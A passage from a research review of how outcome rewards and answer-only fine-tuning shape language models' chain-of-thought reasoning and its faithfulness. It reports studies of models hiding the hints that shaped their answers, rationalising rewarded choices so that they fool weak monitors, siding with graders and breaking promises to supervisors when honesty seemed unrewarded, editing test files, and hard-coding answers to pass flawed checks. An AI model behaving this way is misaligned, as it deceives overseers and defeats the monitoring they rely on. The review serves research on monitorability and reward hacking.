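To find out where such answers come from, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps and 63% for those with other types of fault. Guessing can't easily explain this, because AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and another benchmark asks for formulas and functions. Mang and colleagues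 think the model memorised many of the answers during pre-training, though they describe the link as a correlation. A model that can recall the answer can earn the reward without valid steps, so the reward does little to teach them.

The flaws made a large difference to measured ability. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the outcome-trained model found a solution with both a correct answer and correct reasoning for only 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. When Mang and colleagues instead rewarded the same base model for meeting a marking scheme written for each problem, that figure rose to 62.6% and the number of miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Larger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. On 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 had unsound reasoning. Those models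 date from 2025, and the questions were chosen because they were likely to produce unsound reasoning.

Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after outcome training and found that its reasoning improved. Mang and colleagues compared outcome training with a reward for the solution itself and found that outcome training left many flaws in place. Both findings can be true because the comparisons differ. The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ suggests that outcome rewards improve reasoning most on problems that the model can't answer without reasoning.

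Later studies have mostly added limits to the optimistic view. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identified problems that the model sometimes answered correctly but on which its reasoning did not improve during training, even when the researchers trained only on easier, learnable problems. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the starting model matters. If that model gets later steps wrong so often that correct intermediate steps rarely lead to correct final answers, training can settle on a poor strategy even for very simple combinations of steps.

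*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that outcome training made reasoning on grade-school maths problems more coherent from step to step, especially on problems that the model got right only after training. The study cautions that an argument can still be invalid even when each step follows smoothly from the last. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the model's internal representations and concluded that training changed the distribution of outputs without reshaping how the model represents arithmetic errors.

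### Whether the model admits what influenced it

Valid steps can still misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A or metadata containing the answer. When the hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

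Some of the hints would matter to an overseer. In one, the prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the correct answer. Claude acknowledged this class of hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic's researchers expected outcome training to help because a model that needs its chain of thought to solve hard problems should rely on it more, and might then be more likely to write down what it was using. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems with a reward for correct answers. Faithfulness at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. Despite much more training, it then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad test of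 knowledge, and at 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In a second experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers and the researchers rewarded the model for choosing them. The model learned to choose the hinted answer on more than 99% of prompts. In most of the environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and it often invented a justification for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, the question is which of four things increases cancer risk, and a hint points to fish. The model argues at length that fish is correct and never mentions the hint.

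This is to be expected if the admission makes no difference to the reward, as with the hard-coded answers discussed earlier. The levelling-off is also consistent with this. Maths and coding problems can train a model to use its chain of thought for calculation, but the model earns no reward for reporting a hint that needs no calculation. Anthropic notes that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing its reasons.

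Other measures of faithfulness have both risen and fallen under outcome training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning, and whether an outside checker could reproduce the answer from the reasoning alone. The second measure fell on 17 tasks. On some tasks, cutting the trained model's reasoning short barely changed its answers. After training, the answers depended on the reasoning only on tasks where they had already done so before training.

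*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that outcome rewards made small models write more unfaithful steps on the way to correct answers. In models that take both images and text, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness often declined as training went on. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) did find gains in monitorability, but they depended strongly on the training data. The study attributed them to more concentrated output distributions and closer attention to the prompt, rather than stronger dependence on the reasoning. These results are mixed, so a developer can't infer from a gain in accuracy that a model's chain of thought has become more or less faithful.

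### Reasoning towards a rewarded conclusion

A model may also accurately report reasoning that was biased from the start. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from users they could manipulate, and the models' reasoning came to include justifications for manipulating them. The paper called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of arguing for what one already wants to believe.

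Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied the effect in models that reason before every answer. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, on one habit at a time. In four of the five tasks, the habit was a preference for safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. A program gave 1 point if the model recommended the preferred option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for badly formatted responses. The fifth task rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and another copy of Llama scored the responses. Howe and Carroll say that nothing in the training put direct pressure on the content of the reasoning. They don't say clearly whether the Llama scorer could read the reasoning, so the four preference tasks are a better test of how rewarding only the answer affects it.

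After training, the model received a "constitution", a list of principles that contradicted the habit it had learned. For example, a model trained to prefer immediate payoffs was told to weigh long-term benefit. As training progressed, models followed the constitution less and argued more strenuously that they were following it. One model chose the immediate payoff on the grounds that it might not need the larger amount in a year. Another, trained to comply with harmful requests, reasoned that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism.

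Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model from Google, rated how motivated each piece of reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. Its rating was within one point of a human's in 46 of 50 sampled cases. Its ratings rose over training in all five tasks, though Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. In the main experiment, the prompts for the four preference tasks asked the model for its own view before it went through the constitution, which invites rationalisation. When Howe and Carroll instead told models simply to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

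The result matters for monitoring because reading the chain of thought made a weak monitor worse at its job. An untrained copy of Llama 3 8B judged whether each response complied with the constitution, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning as well. As training continued, there were more cases in which it caught the violation from the answer alone but approved the response after reading the reasoning. Gemini was misled in at most 2 of about 60 cases, but developers often use small models as monitors to save money and time.

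During training the model had no constitution to follow, and any reasoning that ended in the preferred recommendation earned the reward. Nothing in training taught the model that an argument should sometimes lead it to the other option. However, all of the rewarded behaviour conflicted with the later instructions. Howe and Carroll doubt that a frontier developer would train entirely on such data, and they leave open what would happen if only 5% of the data were like this.

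### Reasoning about the grader

A model might learn to find out what the grader rewards instead of learning a particular conclusion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed evidence for the earlier remark that later versions of one OpenAI model, o3, more often did what they expected the grader to reward. The evidence comes from four checkpoints (saved versions) of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

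Behaviour doesn't normally show whether a model serves its grader or its developer, because it would act the same way whenever the two agree. To make them disagree, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it. If the copies then wrote code in different styles, the difference showed whose preference they followed.

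Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against the developer, the users and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little or no such trend.

The same method can create tasks in which honesty conflicts with what the grader rewards. In one, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

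| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest otherwise. It could therefore look well behaved on a test it recognised as a test of honesty. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would probably run unit tests, made the promise and used the tool anyway.

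Højmark and colleagues hypothesise that outcome rewards caused the change in the o3 run, but they do not list the rewards used, so the run's results can't establish this. A further experiment supports the hypothesis. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding problems with a reward for passing unit tests and no supervision of the process. Both learned to cheat by editing the test files. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to a harmless choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift was 15 points compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to edit them seems to have made the models more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

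The chain of thought reveals some of a model's attention to grading. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models, in settings ranging from alignment tests to games. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reported that the model showed awareness of being evaluated in 2% of cases at an early checkpoint and 20.6% at a late one. But Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts on their targeted tests, and wrote about the grader in only 30% to 32%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

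### What the reward selects for

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model can get exactly the same reward honestly or dishonestly. The model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another that tests the solution, and it can edit both. The reward depended on whether the test passed, plus a little for formatting. The researchers separately checked whether the expression was right, but did not use this check in the reward.

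Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the rest got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those passed by cheating. Two of the models fine-tuned this way went on to cheat on more than 96% of problems, and genuine solutions declined as cheating spread. A Llama model of similar size had the same fine-tuning and almost never cheated. The reward was identical throughout, so whether a model got better at arithmetic or at editing the test depended on what it already tended to do.

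An outcome reward selects for reasoning that makes a rewarded output more likely. That reasoning may be a valid derivation when a competition problem is new, or a few plausible lines before a remembered answer when the problem is old. In a carelessly built coding environment, it may be a good guess about what the grader checks. Penalising content in the output can also change the content of the reasoning, since the update affects both.

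An outcome reward doesn't select for or against anything that leaves the score unchanged, such as whether the text mentions a hint, whether an unnecessary step is true, or whether an argument was made in good faith. These features can still drift by chance or change through shared weights, and a developer who watched only the training reward wouldn't be able to see this.

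## What fine-tuning on answers alone does to the reasoning

In supervised fine-tuning on answers alone, each training example goes straight from question to answer, often because developers have correct answers but no reasoning to go with them. A model that imitates such examples learns the answers, and it can also learn to skip the reasoning. Under an outcome reward, by contrast, the model writes its own chain of thought, and the update reinforces whatever reasoning came before a good answer.

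### Imitating an empty chain of thought

Many reasoning models write their chain of thought between an opening and a closing tag. When the reasoning is missing from the data, a developer can include the two tags with nothing between them or leave the tags out. Either way, the example pairs the question $x$ with one particular chain of thought, the empty one, written $\varnothing$ here. The fine-tuning loss for the example is then

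$$L = -\log \pi(\varnothing \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi(y \mid x, \varnothing).$$

Lowering $-\log \pi(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ teaches the model the answer, while lowering $-\log \pi(\varnothing \mid x)$ teaches it to write no reasoning. The probabilities of all possible chains of thought sum to 1, so making the empty one more likely reduces the total probability of the others.

This can happen quickly. Suppose a model skips its reasoning on a share $p$ = 1% of questions, and a single log-odds parameter controls $p$. The imitation gradient on that parameter is $1-p$, which is largest when the model almost never does what the example shows. Here it is 0.99, so with the step size of 5 from the earlier example, one update raises the share from 1% to 59%. An outcome reward needed about 55 updates to bring style A from 1% to 50%, mostly because its gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$. Real fine-tuning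 takes much smaller steps, but the contrast between imitation and outcome rewards remains.

An outcome reward favours skipping the reasoning only if direct answers score better than average, whereas fine-tuning on answers alone trains the model to skip it however well direct answers score. In the latent-variable view, the probability of the correct answer is a sum over possible chains of thought, and answer-only fine-tuning raises only the term with no reasoning. If the model needs to work a problem out, the other terms can shrink by more than this one grows, making a correct answer less likely.

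In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on medical questions and answers with no written reasoning. The model's accuracy on that same task fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its responses became 29% shorter on average. Shenfeld and colleagues interpret the shorter responses as a collapse in reasoning, but an average length can't show whether the model reasoned more briefly every time or sometimes not at all.

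Some developers deliberately train models to produce an empty chain of thought. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models that can answer with or without thinking. Training examples for the non-thinking mode have a flag in the prompt and an empty reasoning block in the response, so a developer can later turn thinking off by inserting an empty block. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on another model with both modes, warns that training only on non-thinking data may degrade reasoning, while training only on reasoning traces can make a model too wordy. Google Cloud's tuning guide for Gemini 2.5 says that the model "omits the thinking process" during supervised fine-tuning, and suggests turning thinking off or down to its lowest setting for tuned tasks.

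### Accuracy rises while the traces disappear

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) measures whether a model produces a reasoning trace separately from whether its answer is correct, to find out when the model stops reasoning. Reasoning counts as valid if it is complete, non-empty and separable from the answer. Invalid reasoning is either empty (tags with nothing between them), missing (no trace to extract) or truncated (a trace that starts but never closes). The paper reports the share of responses with valid reasoning, pass@1 (accuracy on a single attempt), and accuracy among only the responses with valid reasoning.

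The team fine-tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. Every 100 steps, they tested each model on 256 questions each in chemistry, grade-school maths (the GSM8K benchmark) and coding. The table gives the chemistry and maths results before training and after 2,000 steps, averaged over two training runs. The margins of error for the trained models are up to about 7 percentage points.

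| Model | Training format | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid reasoning | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 29% | 73% | 95% | 98% |
| | Empty tags (default) | 54% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| | No tags | 52% | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| Nemotron-7B | Before training | 34% | 73% | 95% | 100% |
| | Empty tags | 51% | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| | No tags (default) | 54% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
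| Llama-R1-8B | Before training | 32% | 57% | 86% | 94% |
| | Empty tags | 43% | 71% | 70% | 100% |
| | No tags (default) | 55% | 0% | 70% | 59% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before training | 24% | 84% | 97% | 100% |
| | Empty tags | 23% | 62% | 75% | 80% |
| | No tags (default) | 20% | 59% | 41% | 45% |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid reasoning on chemistry in both formats while their accuracy rose above 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the loss. With empty tags, Qwen3-8B's rate of valid reasoning fell to about 10% by step 400 and to zero by step 700.

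The training answers help explain how accuracy could rise. Each gave an explanation before the final answer, but outside the reasoning tags, so the models may have learned to do some of their reasoning in the visible output. That would preserve some of the benefit of writing out the reasoning, but a monitor that reads only the tagged trace would have nothing to read.

On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, Qwen3-8B with empty tags produced valid reasoning 60% of the time. It scored 80% overall and 98% when its reasoning was valid. Twist and colleagues regard this as the characteristic sign of collapse, in which a model reasons less often but still reasons well when it does. About 22% of responses had empty reasoning and 18% had truncated reasoning. The truncated responses were probably all wrong, because they contain no separate answer. If so, the model was right more than 90% of the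 time when its reasoning was empty. Most of the lost accuracy would then come from truncated reasoning, and very little from skipped reasoning.

In contrast, Llama-R1-8B with empty tags produced valid reasoning on every GSM8K question, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 70%.

The models' default formats did not reliably protect their reasoning. Qwen3-8B kept more of its reasoning on GSM8K when the examples had no tags, while Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B kept more with empty tags, the opposite of each model's default. Qwen3-8B's earlier training, described in its technical report, may explain its result. The model had learned to associate an empty block with the non-thinking flag, but the chemistry examples had the block without the flag. These examples may have taught it to enter non-thinking mode even when the flag was absent, though Twist and colleagues didn't test this.

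Further runs suggest that the collapse isn't limited to this setup. The larger Qwen3-14B also lost its reasoning on chemistry. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on maths or code instead, the collapse was often strongest in the subject of the training data. Lower learning rates preserved reasoning for longer, but the models also learned less chemistry.

*GRADE* (2026), a study of automatic evaluation for AI tutors, reports a similar problem in a model fine-tuned to give structured labels. When thinking was switched on, the model's reasoning was empty and it wrote free-form maths solutions instead of labels. It scored 0.22 on one measure, compared with 0.72 with thinking off. Thinking had made almost no difference before fine-tuning, so the failure seems to come from combining fine-tuning with thinking.

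Twist and colleagues measure only whether a trace exists, so a trace can count as valid even if it is wrong, irrelevant to the answer or misleading about what caused the answer. They also had GPT-5-mini check the steps in 100 of Qwen3-8B's valid GSM8K traces from before training and 100 from after. It judged 94% and 92% correct, respectively. This is some evidence that the surviving reasoning was still sound, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful.

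### Leaving the empty block out of the loss

If the term $-\log \pi(\varnothing \mid x)$ trains the model to skip its reasoning, one remedy is to remove that term from the loss. ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for open models, recommends this in its guide to fine-tuning Qwen3. The developer keeps the empty tags in each example but masks them, so the model sees an empty block without being trained to write one. Qwen's documentation recommends the same method and, as an alternative, adding the non-thinking flag to every answer-only question. The model can then learn to associate the missing reasoning with the flag, which should better preserve its behaviour when the flag is absent.

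Twist and colleagues tested two versions of masking. One excludes only the empty block from the loss, and the other also excludes the prompt, so that only the response counts. They also tried distillation, using a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, to supply the missing reasoning. It was given each question with its answer and wrote a short summary of the steps between them, succeeding for 90% of the examples. The table shows chemistry accuracy, followed by the share of responses with valid reasoning.

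| Model | Empty tags, no masking | Empty tags masked | Tags and prompt masked | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% / 0% | 43% / 81% | 45% / 83% | 51% / 99% |
| Nemotron-7B | 51% / 0% | 44% / 75% | 50% / 82% | 45% / 98% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 43% / 71% | 42% / 62% | 39% / 54% | 55% / 98% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23% / 62% | 21% / 62% | 32% / 71% | 11% / 24% |

Masking worked as intended for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. On chemistry, the rate of valid reasoning stayed at or above its level before training, and on GSM8K it stayed at essentially 100%. Because the training answers were the same throughout, this is good evidence that the loss on the empty block caused most of the collapse in these two models.

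Masking lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy somewhat, mainly because the model failed to finish its reasoning on 16% to 18% of the chemistry questions. When it finished, it got 53% or 54% right, about the same as the unmasked model got with no trace. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions it finished may have been easier. Still, it suggests that on this task the separate trace reflects propensity more than necessity, in Korbak and colleagues' terms. A developer who selects training methods by accuracy would have no reason to keep the trace, even though it might be useful to a monitor.

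The benefit of masking for Llama-R1-8B is less clear than Twist and colleagues suggest. They compare masking with the model's default format, which has no tags and reduced its valid reasoning to zero. But adding empty tags without masking preserved valid reasoning on 71% of chemistry questions, compared with 62% and 54% for the two masked versions. So most of the improvement seems to come from the format.

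Olmo-3-7B's template inserts the opening tag automatically, so every response starts inside the reasoning block and the model can't easily skip it. When its reasoning fails, it is truncated, meaning the response ends before the block closes. In one run without tags, nearly all the truncated chemistry responses reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, while nearly all the truncated GSM8K responses ended before reaching it because the model stopped early. A larger token budget might let the responses that reached the limit finish, but it wouldn't help the ones that stopped early.

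Distillation made this worse. Olmo-3-7B's valid reasoning on GSM8K fell to 22%, even though GPT-5-mini's traces all had proper closing tags and the same data worked well for the other three models. Twist and colleagues speculate that supervised fine-tuning interacts badly with the reinforcement learning in Olmo's original training, but their experiments don't test this. Early stopping without tags might have a simpler cause, which is that the model has learned to write only an explanation and an answer, and does so inside a block the template has already opened. But that wouldn't explain the failure after distillation.

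Some developers avoid the problem by discarding data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model, trained separately from the same starting point. The version that answers directly is trained on all the conversations, with any reasoning removed, while the thinking version is trained only on conversations that include a reasoning trace. This keeps empty reasoning out of the thinking version's training data, but that version learns nothing from the excluded answers.

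### Filling in the missing reasoning

Another option is to have the model reconstruct the reasoning missing from the data, as in TRICE, the latent-variable method described earlier. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* reports that TRICE typically improved accuracy on new questions more than STaR, an earlier method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning.

Shenfeld and colleagues use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given the question and the example answer, and is prompted for its own response, including the thinking process. The student is given only the question and writes a response. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. Since the teacher is the same kind of reasoning model with more information, its predictions favour reasoning even though the example answer has none.

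On the medical questions where Olmo-3-7B-Think had fallen to 23.5% accuracy, this method raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept responses at 91% of their original length. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. Students sometimes began with phrases such as "Based on the text", even though they had been given no text, because the teacher had been given one. The researchers suppressed this by masking the first few tokens. They also had difficulty using the method to turn a model that doesn't reason into one that does, which fits the idea that it mainly preserves existing behavior.

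*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines two other methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. It found that overfitting or the transfer of existing reasoning behaviour explained most of the reported gains, which did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. This weakens the case for using self-distillation to teach better reasoning, but it matters less if the developer only wants the model to keep reasoning as it already does.

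In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained an inverse model that takes a question and its answer and writes the chain of thought the original model might have used. At first the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, probably because the reasoning was so much longer than the answer. Korman therefore penalized it unless it gave clearly higher probability to reasoning behind correct answers than to reasoning behind incorrect ones. He kept a generated chain only if the original model reached the right answer when given it.

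He tested this on a small Qwen3 model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning. One task was Countdown, the same kind of arithmetic puzzle as in *Countdown-Code*, here with four numbers. On problems that the original model solved at most a quarter of the time, its own reasoning led to a correct answer 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the inverse model's reasoning. One round of fine-tuning on the generated chains raised the success rate on hard problems from 8% to 19%. More reinforcement learning on the same new problems raised it to 23%, but did worse than the fine-tuning when the model had 8 or 32 attempts at each problem.

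The gains were smaller on GSM8K. Korman points out that a Countdown answer is a full expression, which reveals much of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. Like an outcome reward, his filter checks only whether the reasoning leads to the right answer. It would keep a chain containing a miracle step as long as the original model could reach the right answer from there.

### What the reasoning contains when it comes back

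Answer-only training can also change the content of the reasoning a model still writes, as in the earlier example with a shared parameter. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, saw a similar effect in a real model while looking for early signs of reward hacking.

Researchers built coding problems with deliberately flawed automatic checkers and put a hint about the flaw in each prompt. They fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss-20b on solutions that exploited the flaws, with no reasoning in the examples, and then let it reason about the same problems. It still exploited the checker in about 34% of cases, and it generally stated in its reasoning that it intended to. The fine-tuning data contained no such statements. The model had learned to produce the code and, when allowed to reason, wrote a plan that matched it.

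The 34% comes from problems the model had trained on, with the hints still in the prompts, so it doesn't measure how far the habit spreads to new tasks. EleutherAI also doesn't report how often this copy exploited the checker when it answered directly, so we can't tell how much the return of reasoning reduced the bad behaviour.

A further experiment indicates that the plans affected the code. The researchers took the opening words of the reasoning from successful exploit attempts and inserted them into the reasoning of another copy, which had received only one step of training on exploits. That copy exploited the checker in about 0.03% of attempts with no inserted text, 4% with the first five words, and 19% with the first 100. Exploit-related reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced exploits less than 1% of the time. The barely trained copy also assigned far higher probability to the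 openings from the successful attempts than to Claude's, so although the content of the reasoning had changed, the wording was still close to what gpt-oss would normally write.

This is encouraging for monitoring, because training on bad answers left a readable trace of the intention. But that trace may appear late or not at all. When EleutherAI gave a Qwen3 model the same kind of training, exploit-related reasoning generally didn't appear until at least halfway through its chain of thought, whereas in gpt-oss it often appeared within four words.

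How often the reasoning contained signs of an exploit also depended on the stage of training. The researchers trained their main copy of gpt-oss on a separate set of exploits, though they don't say clearly whether those examples included reasoning. They then searched the reasoning in its successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits had no such word, and at a later one 32 of 192 had none. The early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning followed by code that happened to pass a flawed check, so a monitor looking for stated intentions would have missed most of them.

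## What training on reasoning does to the outputs

EleutherAI's copy of gpt-oss wrote plans to exploit flawed checkers after training on examples that contained only code. Training a model to imitate reasoning can also change its outputs, even if the developer approves of every output in the training data. This may be because training reinforces the reasons for an action along with the action. But models can also learn to give good answers from reasoning that is wrong or irrelevant to the problem, so it is hard to say how much the content of the reasoning matters.

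### Honest solutions that led to more hacking

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) provide the most direct example in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems whose prompts included several test cases, one of them wrong. A correct function fails the wrong test, so to pass every test, the model has to special-case that input by writing the test's expected result into its code. The researchers counted any such solution as a hack.

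The researchers built the training data in three steps. First, the model answered the problems under a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's request) that told it to pass the tests, even by special-casing its solution, or it would get no reward. Under this prompt it hacked 28% of the time. Second, they sampled ten solutions per problem and kept one that a judge model classified as honest. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed, leaving 146 examples. Third, they deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the problems, the reasoning and the honest solutions.

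On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before training. A second copy, trained on the same examples of honest code but with the system prompt left in, hacked less often than before training, so the difference comes from removing the prompt.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest examples without the prompt led to nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt. One commenter called this comparison misleading, because a model that sees the prompt during training can learn to hack only when told to. Training on hacks without the prompt increased hacking the most.

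The prompt had affected the model's reasoning in the training data. Half of the chains of thought mentioned the test cases. In 32%, the model stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error and considered adding a condition to work around it, then wrote the correct one-line function. The filter rightly kept this solution, and training then made both the code and the deliberation more likely. Of ten examples drawn at random, the researchers considered two as suspicious as this one, one borderline and seven innocent.

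### Why filtering the outputs was not enough

Filtering out hacks also removes some of the reasoning that leads to them, but only in proportion to how often it does. Write $s$ for the system prompt and $h(z)$ for the probability that the model hacks after writing the chain of thought $z$. The share of kept examples that contain $z$ is then

$$P(z \mid x, s, \text{honest}) = \frac{\pi(z \mid x, s)\,(1 - h(z))}{\sum_{z'} \pi(z' \mid x, s)\,(1 - h(z'))}.$$

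The system prompt raises the probability $\pi(z \mid x, s)$ of reasoning about the tests, and the filter multiplies this probability by $1 - h(z)$. Fine-tuning without the prompt moves the model's ordinary reasoning, $\pi(z \mid x)$, towards the filtered distribution.

Some invented numbers show how hacking can rise. Suppose that under the prompt the model dwells on the tests in 40% of its chains of thought, and hacks in 60% of those cases and one in 15 of the rest. This gives the observed overall hack rate of 28%. Filtering out the hacks leaves a set in which 22% of examples (0.16/0.72) still dwell on the tests. If the model does so only 5% of the time without the prompt, imitating this data makes such reasoning more than four times as common. If the hack rate after each kind of reasoning stays the same, overall hacking doubles from 9% to 19%. Training on the honest code also lowers those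 rates, but it would have to halve them to cancel the change in the reasoning.

The effect of training depends on how the model behaved beforehand. A model that already focuses on the tests 80% of the time would hack in 49% of cases, and imitating the same data would lower that rate to 19%. Azarbal and colleagues saw both increases and decreases when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, however, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

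A rival explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though nothing in them visibly expresses it. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because researchers have mostly seen subliminal learning between models with the same starting weights, and GPT-4o-mini's data also produced the effect in other models. It could still be part of the explanation, since the effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

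Another commenter suspected a selection effect, in which discarding hacks could leave mainly problems where hacking is unnatural. On those problems, talking about a hack without carrying it out may be the most hack-like thing a model can do. Sampling ten solutions per problem largely addresses this, because a problem the model usually hacks can still contribute an honest solution.

Azarbal and colleagues drew their training and test problems from the same distribution, but a reply on the post pointed out that the responses differ, because the researchers filtered out hacks in training and not in testing. They found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. They did not test longer training. One commenter expected that with more training, hacking would eventually fall below its original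 rate, as the effect of the honest code outweighed the change in reasoning. Another suggested that training changes a model's reasoning more easily than its final answers, so a short run mainly changes the reasoning, and the answers then change to stay consistent with it.

### The missing comparison

The experiment did not include a copy of the model trained on the honest code alone. Several commenters asked for one, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable. One commenter guessed that most of the increase in hacking would disappear in such a copy.

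Such a comparison is hard to design. Deleting the reasoning could make the model stop reasoning, as Twist and colleagues found, which would make it an unfair control. Masking the reasoning wouldn't remove its influence. *EKLAV* (2026), which describes a method for training on answers with a teacher's reasoning in the context, notes that the answer tokens still draw on activations at the masked positions, so the loss on the answer produces a gradient at those positions. The masked model would learn to write honest code after considering a hack. That lowers $h(z)$ without directly making the suspicious reasoning more common, so hacking might well fall.

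A better control would keep the code and rewrite the reasoning so that it no longer mentions the tests. Evidence from a different setting suggests that this would change the model's outputs. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun et al., 2026) altered only the reasoning in some training examples, and this changed what models output on tasks absent from the training data, with success rates above 70%. Since the questions and correct answers stayed the same, the altered reasoning must have caused the change.

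### Reinforcing the reasons for an action

Turner argues that the hacking result supports a view he has defended since 2022, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. On this view, rewarding two models for the same honest function can teach them different things if one just solved the problem and the other first considered writing a special case. A developer who labels every output correctly may therefore still reinforce the wrong reasons.

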